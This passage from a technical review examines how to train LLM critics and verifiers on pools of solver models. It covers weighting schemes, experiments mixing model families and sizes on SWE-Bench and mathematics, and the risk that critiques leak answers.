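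Filtering problems by difficulty saves the compute that uniform groups would waste. Tang and colleagues sampled eight solutions to each problem and dropped the problem if all eight were right or all eight were wrong. With a pool of solvers, a researcher has to decide which solvers' solutions to use for filtering. Filtering with one solver keeps problems that are moderately hard for it, but many of these may be trivial for a stronger solver.

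Filtering separately for each solver avoids that but can change each solver's share of the training data. Suppose that, out of 1,000 problems, the weak solver keeps 200, the middling one 600 and the strong one 300. Sampling uniformly from the remaining solver-problem pairs gives the three solvers 18%, 55% and 27% of the training groups. Picking a solver at random first, then one of its problems, restores equal shares. But each of the weak solver's problems then comes up three times as often as each of the middling solver's, so the critic can memorise the weak solver's problems more easily.

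This kind of filter also uses first attempts, while the critic's reward comes from revisions. A solver may fail a problem every time on its own but solve it with good advice. Discarding that problem would remove a case where the critic can help a lot, so it is safer to filter on a few trial revisions if the budget allows.

Predicting which pairs of solver and problem will give mixed results takes less compute. In *V₀*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to estimate from a solver's past results whether it would solve a new problem. They used the estimates to set the number of attempts at each problem while training a 4-billion-parameter solver. On OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems, this improved performance by about 2% over allocation without the estimates. The experiment trained a solver, not a critic, and the estimates were for first attempts. Someone training a critic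 would need to predict whether the solver would succeed after receiving advice.

### Choosing the weights

The right weight for each solver depends on what the critic is for. Suppose solver A will account for 70% of the critic's use, B for 20% and C for 10%, and the current critic adds 8 points for A, 4 for B and 1 for C. Four common rules would give these solvers very different weights in the next round of training.

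| Rule | A | B | C | Status for critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 33% | 33% | 33% | Used with four Llama solvers |
| Proportional to expected use | 70% | 20% | 10% | Borrowed |
| Inversely proportional to current gain | 9% | 18% | 73% | Borrowed |
| Worst case only | 0% | 0% | 100% | Borrowed |

The four-Llama study collected 40,000 attempts and kept 2,000 from each solver, spread evenly over five kinds of task. It used uniform weighting but didn't test it against alternatives, because it trained no critic on the same solvers in other proportions. The other three rules come from other areas of machine learning, and the case for using them on critics rests on reasoning rather than experiments.

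Uniform weighting is easy to apply and needs no forecast, but it gives more weight to families with more models in the pool. If three close relatives of A join the pool, A's family receives two-thirds of the weight. A researcher who wants variety could first divide the weight equally among families and then among the models in each.

Weighting by expected use maximises the average benefit to users if the forecast is right. A second critic might add 5 points for A, 5 for B and 4 for C. The first critic is better when weighted by expected use, averaging 6.5 points against 4.9, but the second is slightly better under uniform weighting, averaging 4.7 against 4.3. The second also looks safer for an untested solver because its benefit depends less on which solver receives it, though three solvers are too few to establish that.

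Giving more weight to solvers with low gains pushes the critic towards the second pattern. Worst-case weighting takes this to its limit by maximising the smallest gain:

max over θ of minᵢ Gᵢ(θ),

where Gᵢ is solver i's critique gain. This is a form of group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. In practice, the algorithm shifts the weights gradually, multiplying each one by exp(−ηGᵢ) and rescaling so that they add up to 1. With η = 0.1 per point, one step from equal weights gives A 22%, B 33% and C 45%. The gains have to come from the raw scores of revisions and first attempts, because the advantages within a group always average zero.

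Sagawa, Koh and colleagues developed the method for large neural networks in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), where the groups were kinds of image or sentence. They found that it did little for networks that could fit every training example, because even the worst group then had almost no training error. It worked much better with strong regularisation, which limits how closely a network fits its training data. Idrissi and colleagues found in *Simple Data Balancing Achieves Competitive Worst-Group-Accuracy* (2022) that just balancing the groups did about as well. Uniform weighting should therefore be the baseline for anything more elaborate.

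Worst-case weighting is also harder to apply to critics, because a low gain doesn't always mean that the critic is doing badly. Solver C may already be right 98% of the time, which leaves at most 2 points to gain, or it may be too weak to carry out any advice. Worst-case weighting would then spend most of the training on groups in which every revision succeeds or every revision fails. Using the final success rate instead of the gain doesn't help, since the weakest solver would nearly always have the lowest rate.

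A better measure is the gap between the current gain and the gain from a critic trained only on that solver, but measuring it requires training an extra critic for each solver. The estimates are also noisy. With 100 problems and a success rate near 50%, the standard error of the success rate alone is 5 points, more than the difference between B and C. Until there are tests on critics, uniform weights across families with a minimum share for each solver seem a better default than optimizing for the worst case.

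### Stored attempts and live solvers

The loop above is online, so every new critique needs a new revision and all the solvers must stay available throughout training, which takes a lot of compute. With an offline pool, researchers collect attempts from several solvers just once. A stronger teacher model then annotates the attempts with critiques, and the critic learns to imitate the teacher. Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) built their training data this way in *Steer, Don't Solve*, using the work of two coding agents.

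An offline pool can include solvers that nobody can run any more, as long as their attempts are still available. The critic is trained on different mistakes and styles, but not on how each solver responds to advice. The teacher may approve a critique that a weak solver can't carry out.

The most relevant comparison comes from the four-Llama study, which trained critics from five starting models, each in two ways, using attempts from the same four solvers. One method used a judge's preferences between critiques, without any revisions, and the other used the results of the solvers' revisions. Critiques from the second method scored 4.6 to 11.4 points higher on how often the revision was preferred to the first attempt, counting ties as half.

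That gap probably overstates the value of running revisions, because the two methods used different loss functions and the test measured almost the same thing as the second method's reward. But the second method also led to higher accuracy. With Llama-3-8B as the critic's starting model, solvers reached 71.0% after revision on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 60.8% when the critic was trained without running revisions.

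*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics* found a much smaller difference in a single-solver test on writing tasks. Revising without any critique raised the solver's score by 0.97 points. The gain was 1.90 with a critic rewarded only for the quality of its critiques, as rated by a judge, and 2.11 with a critic rewarded for better revisions. The largest gain, 2.78, came from rewarding the critic with the score of a judge that saw the critique and the revision together. This judge scored whether the critique found a real weakness, whether the solver followed it and whether that aspect improved. This kind of reward is attractive for a pool of solvers because it gives a critique less credit when a strong solver improves its answer for unrelated reasons.

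The four-Llama study used an intermediate design, running its solvers only before training began. Each critic's starting model wrote four critiques of each of the 8,000 attempts, and the solvers made five revisions per critique, or 160,000 in all. Training then used the stored rewards. This is simpler than keeping four solvers running during training, but the rewards cover only the untrained critic's critiques. They don't measure how the solvers respond to the new critiques it writes as training changes it.

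Tang and colleagues reduced the number of revisions in another way. For the first 600 training steps, they rewarded only the critic's verdict on whether the attempt was right, which requires no revision. For the next 300, they added a reward based on eight revisions per critique. On the AIME25 mathematics problems, one Qwen solver then scored 21.2% after revision, compared with 19.6% when the second stage rewarded only verdicts.

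Training on a pool could use the same division, with stored attempts from many solvers in the verdict stage and a few live solvers in the revision stage. This would show the critic a wide range of mistakes with little compute. But the critic might learn how to phrase its advice only from the live solvers, so these should differ as much as possible in how they respond to critiques.

### Telling the critic which solver it is advising

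Under this objective, the critic sees only the problem and the attempt, which can lower the average success rate when solvers need different advice. The brief critique described earlier succeeded 90% of the time with one solver and 20% with another. Suppose a detailed critique succeeds 60% of the time with either. A critic that can't tell the solvers apart does best by always writing detailed critiques, which average 60%. If it knew which solver it was advising, it could be brief with the first and detailed with the second, and average 75%.

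A critic can often infer which solver wrote an attempt from the text. Each solver's influence on the critic for a given attempt is proportional to wᵢ πᵢ(y₀ | x), so the solvers most likely to have written the attempt matter most. Sun and colleagues' results suggest that models from different developers are easier to tell apart by their text than different sizes of one model. A label naming the solver should therefore add little in a pool of unrelated models and more in a pool of sizes or checkpoints from one family, where the texts look alike but the solvers' abilities differ.

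One experiment gives a rough idea of how much it helps to tailor a critic to its solver. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, three critics with the same starting model and training budget each learned from a different solver. The researchers then used each critic to produce improved answers for training Qwen3-8B. The critic trained on Qwen3-8B itself raised that solver's writing score by 3.63 points, compared with 2.75 for the critic trained on Qwen3-4B and 2.29 for the one trained on Llama-3.2-3B. None of the critics received the solver's name, so the tailoring came entirely from the attempts and rewards in training. A pooled critic might lose about 1 point by compromising between solvers, and a label naming the solver might help it recover that loss. But the solver was scored after further training, so the scores don't directly measure how well it revised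 its answers.

Two projects from 2026 explicitly described the solver to a model, though both models predict success and don't write advice. In Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), *Bringing Value Models Back*, the prompt includes the solver's size and average success rate, and asks the model to judge the solver's ability from its partial solution. The model then estimates the chance that the solver will finish correctly. For a fully trained predictor, this information lowered the mean squared error from 0.058 to 0.051, so the typical error fell only from about 0.24 to 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. For GPT-5, which had no training on this solver, the mean squared error fell from 0.164 to 0.129. The description seems to be most useful to a model that hasn't been trained on the solver. These tests involved only one solver, so they don't show whether the prompt would help a model distinguish between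 several.

Zhang and colleagues described a solver by its record instead. Their predictor reads 256 earlier questions with the solver's results on each, and it was trained on about 247 checkpoints of each of three models. They tested it on pairs of questions that weren't in its training data, one that the solver usually got right and one that it usually got wrong. The predictor gave the first a higher chance of success about 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A conventional predictor, which they kept retraining as the solver changed, did so 51% to 56% of the time. Anyone can collect a record for a new solver, so a critic can use it even when it wasn't trained on that solver and the name would be uninformative.

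Information about the solver also creates a shortcut. If the record shows a strong solver, a model can predict success without reading the question and will usually be right. To counter this, Zhang and colleagues also trained the predictor to rank questions for the same solver. Adding the same bonus to all of a strong solver's scores doesn't change their ranking. In their ablation, adding the ranking objective raised the figure from 68.6% to 70.5%, while ranking alone gave 57.8%. The modest improvement suggests that the shortcut was not the main obstacle.

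A critic that writes critiques could take the same shortcut by approving whatever a strong solver produces. Comparing critiques of the same attempt wouldn't prevent this. If 80% of a solver's attempts are right, "correct" is the rewarded verdict in 80% of the groups of critiques for that solver. Each solver's right and wrong attempts have to be balanced, because a strong solver could still supply most of the right attempts in a pool that is only balanced overall. Tang and colleagues came close to this with their single solver by keeping at most one right and one wrong attempt per problem, and one could apply the same rule separately to each solver in a pool.

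## What mixing model families and sizes has been shown to do

The most direct test of a solver pool so far comes from software engineering. Gandhi and colleagues trained critics on the work of one coding solver, another, or both, then counted how many more programming tasks two solvers completed with each critic's written advice. The larger of two critics did best overall when trained on both solvers' work, but the advantage was small and the mixed training set was also larger.

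### One training solver or two

The test used SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from 12 open-source Python projects. A solver resolves an issue only if its code passes hidden tests. The solver had up to 150 steps, such as opening a file or running a command, and in this comparison the critic commented after every five steps. Before commenting, the critic read the task, the work so far and its own earlier comments. It checked for 12 kinds of error, such as repeating a failed step or misunderstanding the problem, judged whether the solver was on track, and added a sentence or two of guidance.

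To build the training data, Gandhi and colleagues ran Meta's coding model CWM-32B and Qwen3-Next-80B on 500 other tasks from the same projects. Claude Opus 4.6 commented on their work, and the critics, Qwen3 models with 4 or 8 billion parameters, learned to imitate its comments. The critics could see how each solver had reacted to Claude's earlier advice, but the training did not reward advice for leading to a fix.

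Without a critic, Qwen3-Next-80B resolved 100 of the 500 issues and Qwen3-32B resolved 44. The table shows how much each critic added.

| Critic | Source of training attempts | Gain for Qwen3-Next-80B | Gain for Qwen3-32B | Extra issues resolved, both solvers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | CWM only | 3.6 points (18 issues) | 2.6 points (13 issues) | 31 |
| 8B | Qwen only | 6.2 points (31 issues) | 1.8 points (9 issues) | 40 |
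| 8B | Both | 5.2 points (26 issues) | 5.0 points (25 issues) | 51 |
| 4B | Qwen only | 4.6 points (23 issues) | 2.0 points (10 issues) | 33 |
| 4B | Both | 4.2 points (21 issues) | 2.6 points (13 issues) | 34 |

The 8B results are consistent with variety reducing overfitting. Compared with the Qwen-only critic, the mixed critic resolved 5 fewer issues with Qwen3-Next-80B, which had supplied training attempts, and 16 more with Qwen3-32B, which had not. Qwen3-32B didn't seem to benefit much from being in the same family as a training solver, since it gained slightly less from the Qwen-only critic than from the CWM-only one. With the 4B critic, however, the same change in training data led one solver to resolve only a few more issues and the other a few fewer, for a net gain of one.

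The mixed corpus was about twice as large as the CWM corpus. According to the paper's appendix, the CWM corpus contained 4,532 critiques, and the mix added a "comparable" number from Qwen. Every critic trained for three passes through its data, so the mixed critic also had about twice as many updates as the CWM-only critic. The paper doesn't give the size of the Qwen-only corpus, but if it was the Qwen half of the mix, the mixed critic also had about twice the data and updates of the Qwen-only critic. A fairer test would keep the total number of critiques fixed and take half from each solver.

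Most of the differences are also small enough to be noise. One of the paper's main results, a gain of 5.6 points for Qwen3-32B, has a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 2.8 points, or 14 issues. If comparisons between two critics are about equally noisy, then of the six comparisons between a mixed critic and a single-source critic, only the mixed critic's 16-issue lead over the Qwen-only critic exceeds that margin, and only slightly. One result of that size in six comparisons is weak evidence.

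It is also unclear which model produced the Qwen attempts. The passage on this comparison names Qwen3-8B, but the setup description, main results and appendix all name Qwen3-Next-80B. Qwen3-8B is the starting model for the larger critic, so naming it here is probably a mistake. If Qwen3-8B did produce the attempts, neither test solver contributed to the Qwen-only critic's training, so training on Qwen3-Next-80B's attempts can't explain the critic's larger gain with that solver.

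### Solvers from other families

Gandhi and colleagues also tried their mixed-data critics with four solvers from other developers: GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B and o3-mini from OpenAI, and GLM-4.7-Flash from Z.AI. With the best critic for each, GPT-OSS-20B gained 11.8 percentage points, GPT-OSS-120B 14.4, GLM-4.7-Flash 16.0 and o3-mini 10.4. These solvers resolved 52 to 80 more issues out of 500, compared with 28 more for Qwen3-32B and 31 more for Qwen3-Next-80B. On 300 issues in languages other than Python, the 8B critic helped each of the two Qwen solvers resolve six more.

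These are among the largest gains from a small critic on solvers it never trained with, but they can't be attributed to the mix. The CWM-only and Qwen-only critics never advised the four outside solvers, so a critic trained on a single solver might have done just as well. Testing this would take fairly little compute, because the critics already exist and only the solvers would have to run again.

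Some of the gain comes from getting solvers to submit their work. A solver that runs out of steps before submitting scores nothing, even if its code is correct. Once a solver has used 100 of its 150 steps, the critic's prompt gives the number of steps left and asks the critic to favour submission. An untrained critic receives the same prompt, so its results show roughly how much the reminders achieve without training. The table gives results for the 4B critic after imitation and then a round of DPO on pairs of its own critiques, which a judge model ranked for correctness and clarity.

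| Solver | Resolved alone (%) | Resolved, untrained critic (%) | Resolved, trained critic (%) | Submitted alone (%) | Submitted, untrained critic (%) | Submitted, trained critic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B (in the mix) | 20.0 | 20.2 | 26.2 | 92.6 | 99.8 | 99.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 8.8 | 10.2 | 14.4 | 74.8 | 90.0 | 69.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.0 | 6.8 | 14.8 | 58.4 | 98.8 | 99.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.4 | 16.8 | 34.8 | 95.2 | 100.0 | 99.2 |
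| GLM-4.7-Flash | 21.6 | 29.8 | 35.8 | 36.0 | 70.4 | 79.2 |
| o3-mini | 19.0 | 20.4 | 28.2 | 99.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Submission matters most for GLM-4.7-Flash. On its own, it submitted 180 times and resolved 108 issues, or 60% of its submissions. With the trained critic, it submitted 396 times and resolved 179, or 45%. The extra submissions were probably on harder issues, so the lower rate doesn't mean the advice did harm. But the solver resolved 71 more issues because it submitted more often, and with an untrained critic it already resolved 41 more than it did alone.

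More frequent submission explains much less of the improvement for the OpenAI solvers. o3-mini already submitted in almost every run but resolved 46 more issues with the trained critic. GPT-OSS-120B submitted 20 more times and resolved 72 more issues. The critic also helped it find the right part of the code. The solver edited at least one of the files edited by the reference fix in 75.8% of runs, up from 57.4%. GPT-OSS-20B's submission rate rose from 58.4% to nearly 100%, but its success rate per submission also rose, from about 5% to 15%.

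Compared with the untrained critic, the trained critic added 4.2 points for Qwen3-32B, 6.0 for Qwen3-Next-80B and GLM-4.7-Flash, and 7.8 to 18.0 for the OpenAI solvers. Part of this gain may come from the critic learning to follow the required format. The untrained 8B critic followed it 43.4% of the time, and 19.3% of its outputs contained invented commands. After training, those figures were 85.8% and 0%. A critic could learn the format from any one solver's attempts, and this would help every solver.

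### Four Llama solvers and a fifth

*Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* has the widest solver pool used to train a critic whose reward came from revisions. Its training solvers were Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and Llama-3-8B, and its held-out solver was Llama-3-70B. The pool varied in size and generation but not in family. Because the held-out solver was a larger version of a model in the pool, this is an easier test of transfer than one with a solver from another developer.

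The score is again how often GPT-4, the judge model, preferred the revision to the first attempt. The table shows how much the trained critics raised this score compared with the same critic before training and with solvers that revised without a critic.

| Critic's starting model | Over untrained critic: training solvers, average | Over untrained critic: held-out solver | Over revising alone: training solvers, average | Over revising alone: held-out solver |
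|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 10.2 | 10.6 | 9.4 | 4.6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 7.8 | 10.7 | 10.1 | 6.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 8.2 | 9.7 | 14.3 | 1.6 |
| Auto-J-13B | 8.1 | 13.4 | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| UltraCM-13B | 14.3 | 18.9 | 7.1 | 2.8 |

Compared with an untrained critic, all five trained critics helped the held-out solver, Llama-3-70B, at least as much as they helped the average training solver. Much of this apparent transfer was recovery from the untrained critics' bad advice, which lowered Llama-3-70B's score from 87.5% when it revised alone to between 71.4% and 82.9%.

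Measured against revising alone, the held-out solver gained less from every critic than the training solvers did. It also had much less room to improve, at most 12.5 points compared with about 31 for the average training solver. As a share of that room, the held-out solver gained more than the training solvers did with three of the critics, about the same with UltraCM-13B and much less with Llama-3-8B. So the critics' skill carried over to a larger solver from the same family, but it's unclear whether any of it was lost.

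Every trained critic in the four-Llama study learned from the same four solvers, so this study also lacks a comparison that isolates the effect of mixing them. A critic trained only with Llama-3-8B might have helped Llama-3-70B just as much.

Tang and colleagues trained each of their two critics with a single solver instead of a pool. They used Qwen2.5-14B for one and a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 for the other, and each solver was also its critic's starting model. They didn't test either critic with the other's solver, which would have shown how much each critic had specialised.

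### Advice that contains the answer

A critic that gives solvers its own solutions can appear to transfer well. Suppose it can solve 40% of the tasks and always writes out its solution, which solvers always copy. A solver that solves 10% of the tasks alone gains 30 points, and one that solves 20% gains 20 points. With a pool of weak solvers, such a critic could earn high rewards throughout training and look equally good on weak held-out solvers.

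Gandhi and colleagues measured how often this happened with Claude Opus 4.6, the model that wrote their training critiques. They gave Claude two prompts, one that allowed detailed instructions and one that allowed only high-level advice. They then calculated what share of the lines in the solver's final code came directly from the critiques. The table covers a sample of up to 50 issues for each prompt.

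| Claude's prompt | Steps between critiques | Average share of code copied | Cases with over 30% copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 5 | 32% | 23 of 50 |
| High-level | 5 | 1% | 1 of 50 |
| Detailed | 10 | 27% | 10 of 49 |
| High-level | 10 | 0% | 0 of 49 |

In one case, Claude wrote out the code before and after the fix, and the solver copied its entire patch from that. In another, Claude suggested that the solver could either change the existing code or add a new class. The solver chose the new class, wrote 46 lines around it and failed. Copying helps when the critic commits to a correct fix, but the solver can also copy the critic's mistakes.

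Claude's advice was much more effective when it could include details. Qwen3-32B resolved 26.8% of the 500 issues with high-level advice and 40.6% with detailed advice. Qwen3-Next-80B resolved 38.2% and 48.0%, respectively. Gandhi and colleagues attribute the difference to copying, which is plausible, but detailed critiques also contain more diagnosis, and the presence of copied lines doesn't show which of the two caused the improvement.

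High-level advice still tripled Qwen3-32B's success rate from 8.8%, with almost no copying of code. This is good evidence that critiques can help a lot without supplying the answer, at least when the critic is much stronger than the solver.

Gandhi and colleagues therefore trained their own critics only on high-level advice. In the prompt for the training data, they told Claude not to give commands, code, specific technical approaches or directions to particular parts of the code. They also told it to assume that the solver was competent and to interrupt only on clear evidence of a problem.

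This restriction did not visibly hurt the small critics. The 8B critic trained on high-level advice helped Qwen3-32B resolve 13.8% of issues, compared with 12.6% for one trained on detailed advice. With Qwen3-Next-80B, the figures were 25.2% and 24.6%. A small model probably can't work out most of the fixes that Claude could supply, so it gains little from imitating them. The critic trained on detailed advice was at a slight disadvantage, because the CWM part of its training data had 3,135 examples instead of 4,532.

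One of the paper's examples shows the kind of advice the prompt aims for, where the critic points out a fault in how the solver is working and leaves the coding to the solver. The solver kept running an editing command that inserted another copy of the same method each time. The trained critic told it to stop using that command and rewrite the file another way, and the solver submitted a correct patch ten steps later.

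In another example, the critic came closer to giving the answer. A missing package had stopped a solver from running its tests, and the critic told the solver to work around the problem or read the code directly. But it also named the file and line where it thought the bug was, which the prompt for the training data had explicitly forbidden. The copying analysis covered only Claude, so it's unclear how often the trained critics did this. Counting copied lines would also miss such hints, because a bug's location can be most of the answer without containing any code.

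The results across solvers still make it unlikely that the solvers simply copied the 4B critic's solutions. If they had, they should all have ended up at about the same success rate, but Qwen3-Next-80B and GPT-OSS-120B both started at about 20% and reached 26.2% and 34.8% with the same critic. A 4-billion-parameter critic is also unlikely to solve many of these issues by itself. Copying is a greater concern in mathematics, where a critic can easily pass on a short answer, as Polezhaev and colleagues' critic did.

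Tang and colleagues removed critiques that might leak a solution from the data for their first training stage, but the critic can still learn to include answers later, when it is rewarded for correct revisions. A stronger check would be to give a solver a critique of another solver's attempt at the same problem. If that helps as much as a critique of its own attempt, the critic is probably supplying a solution rather than responding to the solver's mistakes. Researchers could run this check on any pool, since different solvers have already attempted the same problems.

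### Mixed solvers for scoring finished work

Mixing solvers has a clearer benefit for models that only score finished attempts, though even for these models the benefit depends on the measure. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) trained verifiers for coding agents. The verifier reads everything a solver did and its final code, then answers yes or no to whether the solver resolved the issue. The score is the probability of "yes" relative to "no".

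They tested three kinds of training data with two solvers, Qwen3-Coder-Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Max. The on-policy data came from the solver under test, the off-policy data came from Claude Sonnet 4, and the mixed data combined the two. Each solver attempted all 500 SWE-Bench Verified issues 32 times. On a single attempt, Flash resolved 51.6% and Max 67.0%. The last column shows the success rate when the verifier chose the best of the 32 attempts.

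| Solver | Training data | AUC | Calibration error | Best of 32 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash | On-policy | 0.785 | 0.148 | 58.6 |
| Flash | Off-policy | 0.778 | 0.113 | 58.2 |
| Flash | Mixed | 0.804 | 0.033 | 59.6 |
| Max | On-policy | 0.727 | 0.067 | 71.0 |
| Max | Off-policy | 0.728 | 0.145 | 70.6 |
| Max | Mixed | 0.751 | 0.082 | 70.2 |

AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen successful attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. If two successes score 0.9 and 0.4 and two failures score 0.6 and 0.2, the success scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

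Calibration concerns whether the scores can be read as probabilities. Shum and colleagues sort the attempts into ten bins by score and calculate

calibration error = Σ (share of attempts in the bin) × |average score − actual success rate|.

If a quarter of all attempts score about 0.9 but only 60% of those attempts succeed, that bin adds 0.25 × (0.9 − 0.6) = 0.075 to the calibration error. A verifier can rank attempts perfectly and still be badly calibrated, for example if all its scores are too high.

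Training critics on mixed data gave the best AUC for both solvers, but it improved the choice of the best attempt only for Flash. Compared with on-policy data, mixed data led to 5 more resolved issues for Flash and 4 fewer for Max, both small changes. Calibration improved greatly for Flash but became slightly worse for Max.

AUC and selection can move in opposite directions because selection depends only on the highest score for each issue. If a failed attempt gets that score, the verifier selects it, however well it ranks the other 31. AUC also compares attempts at different issues, so a verifier that only recognised easy issues could get a good AUC while being useless for choosing between 32 attempts at the same issue.

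The off-policy results may be more relevant to transfer than the mixed ones, because the mix included the solver under test. A verifier trained only on Claude's attempts had almost the same AUC as one trained on the Qwen solver's own attempts, so the change of model family made little difference, at least for ranking finished code. Shum and colleagues don't say whether the three training sets were the same size, so the small advantage of mixing could again come from more data.

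They argue that AUC and calibration matter when a verifier's scores serve as rewards for training a solver. Two of their early verifiers improved selection by 4.7 and 4.5 points, but their AUCs differed by 0.095. Training with the better-ranking verifier went smoothly, while training with the other became unstable and collapsed. The better-ranking verifier was trained on attempts from mixed solvers, but its data also had more varied tasks and a larger share of successful attempts. In a separate comparison with Flash, calibration error was 0.080 with two successes per failure and 0.185 with one success per four failures. The mix of solvers may therefore have had little to do with the collapse.

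The final SWE-RM verifier learned from about 100,000 attempts by several solvers. It also worked on OpenHands-LM-32B, which wasn't one of those solvers, reaching 48.8% when choosing among 32 attempts, compared with 44.6% for the best earlier verifier of this kind. The verifier released with SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks for coding agents, reached 41.6%, although Shum and colleagues list its 2,636 training attempts as also coming from a mix of solvers. With Flash, the SWE-Gym verifier chose no better than a single attempt. It had far less data, and its mix of solvers couldn't make up for a reading limit of about 32,000 tokens, which covered only 12.5% of the attempts when Shum and colleagues tested different limits.

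Training on more varied tasks did not clearly help either. A verifier trained on issues from one collection, SWE-rebench, had a slightly higher AUC than one trained on three collections, and the two were equally good at choosing the best attempt. The main benefit of the extra collections was slightly better calibration.

Other verifiers transfer less evenly between solvers. In *AutoPyVerifier*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) had language models write short Python checks based on GPT-4.1's answers, then applied the checks to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's answers. On a test of calling software functions, GPT-5.4's checks scored 85.1 out of 100 with GPT-4.1 but only 49.7 with Flash-Lite. On an instruction-following test, the score for Gemini 3.1 Pro's checks barely changed, from 81.5 to 79.5.

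The broadest pool of model families for mathematics is in *AURORA* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2025), which trained a 7-billion-parameter model to score each step of a solution. The main text describes five solvers and two prompts, while the appendix lists seven solvers and three prompts. The seven come from the Qwen, Llama, Yi and INF families, range from 8 to 72 billion parameters, and include two that write long chains of reasoning. The resulting dataset had 690,000 examples.

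Solvers in such a pool divide their work in different ways. One may put each step on its own line, while another breaks a single equation over several lines. Tan and colleagues therefore had a large Qwen model split the solutions by meaning instead of by line breaks. The same model then judged every step under three prompts, and its average verdict became the training label. Half of the scoring model's training examples also included the correct final answer.

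On ProcessBench, the AURORA model scored 74.3, while a model of the same size trained only on solutions from Qwen solvers scored 73.5. The gap was much wider, 74.5 to 65.6, on Tan and colleagues' own benchmark, which includes longer solutions and requires a verdict on every step.

The wider pool may not explain AURORA's advantage over the Qwen-only model, which had learned to find only the first mistake, while the benchmark also scores later steps. The benchmark also took its solutions from the seven solvers listed for AURORA's training pool, so they weren't clearly held out. Tan and colleagues found that combining several labelling prompts and supplying the correct answer both improved accuracy, but they didn't train a version with fewer solvers.

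## Training on weaker, stronger, older and newer solvers

Drawing a solver pool from several developers doesn't guarantee that its solvers differ in strength. In the most controlled experiment on this, some judges were trained on weak solvers from three developers and others on strong solvers from the same three. The first group was up to 7.6 points less accurate than the second on strong solvers' answers. Like almost all research on solver strength, the experiment measured verdicts on finished answers, so it suggests how well a critic might spot a strong solver's mistakes, but not whether that solver could use the critic's advice.

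### Judges trained on weak or strong solvers

In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied how well a judge trained on responses from today's models can assess responses from later ones. They gave nine models problems from DeepScaleR, a collection of 40,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems, and sampled 20 attempts at each problem. The models fell into two groups by pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is correct.

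| Group | Solvers | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B | 0.17 to 0.26 |
| Strong | Gemma-3-12B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B, Llama-3.3-70B, Mistral-Small-24B | 0.42 to 0.50 |

The strong solvers were also generally newer, so the experiment can't separate a solver's age from its strength.

Each example paired a correct and an incorrect attempt at the same problem, and the judge had to pick the correct one. Both attempts came from the same solver, so the judge couldn't rely on differences in style between solvers. The judge saw each pair in both orders and scored a point only if it chose correctly both times. Random guessing would score 25%, and always choosing the first attempt would score zero.

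The three judges started from Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-Small-24B. Singh and colleagues trained one version of each on about 70,000 weak examples and another on the same number of strong examples, using the same problems for both. GPT-4o wrote the explanations and verdicts that the judges learned from. With SFT, a judge imitated explanations that had led to the right verdict. With DPO, it learned to prefer those explanations to ones that had led to the wrong verdict. The third method combined the SFT and DPO losses with equal weight.

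Singh and colleagues then compared the judges' accuracies. J_weak is a judge trained on weak solvers' attempts, and J_strong is one trained on strong solvers' attempts. Acc_strong(J_weak) is the accuracy of J_weak on strong solvers' attempts, and the other accuracies are written the same way. The examples use Ministral-8B trained with the combined method.

| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
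| FutureProof | Acc_strong(J_weak) − Acc_weak(J_weak) | 53.26 − 56.72 = −3.46 |
| RefreshAdvantage | Acc_strong(J_strong) − Acc_strong(J_weak) | 60.86 − 53.26 = +7.60 |
| BackCompatibility | Acc_weak(J_strong) − Acc_weak(J_weak) | 58.82 − 56.72 = +2.10 |

FutureProof compares one judge's accuracy on two sets of attempts. The other two measures compare two judges on the same set of attempts, using strong attempts for RefreshAdvantage and weak attempts for BackCompatibility. The next table gives all nine results, in percentage points, on problems that weren't in the training data.

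| Judge | Training method | FutureProof | RefreshAdvantage | BackCompatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT | −4.15 | +0.30 | −1.94 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DPO | −5.47 | +6.97 | +0.20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT and DPO | −3.18 | +3.98 | −0.87 |
| Ministral-8B | SFT | −4.02 | +1.99 | −3.31 |
| Ministral-8B | DPO | −1.55 | +4.29 | +0.74 |
| Ministral-8B | SFT and DPO | −3.46 | +7.60 | +2.10 |
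| Mistral-Small-24B | SFT | −0.92 | +1.13 | −1.64 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | DPO | −3.20 | +4.37 | −2.26 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | SFT and DPO | −6.20 | +5.93 | −2.89 |

Every judge trained on weak solvers did worse on strong solvers' attempts than on weak solvers' attempts, and every judge improved when retrained on strong solvers. Ministral-8B with the combined method gained the most, 7.60 points. (The paper's text reports a gain of this size for the 24-billion-parameter judge with DPO, but that judge's gain is 4.37 points when calculated from the listed accuracies.) Retraining lowered accuracy on weak solvers' attempts by only 1.1 points on average and 3.3 at most.

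Each test set had about 2,500 pairs, so each accuracy has a standard error of about one point. The small gains from retraining with SFT could be noise, but most of the gains with DPO or the combined method are too large to be noise.

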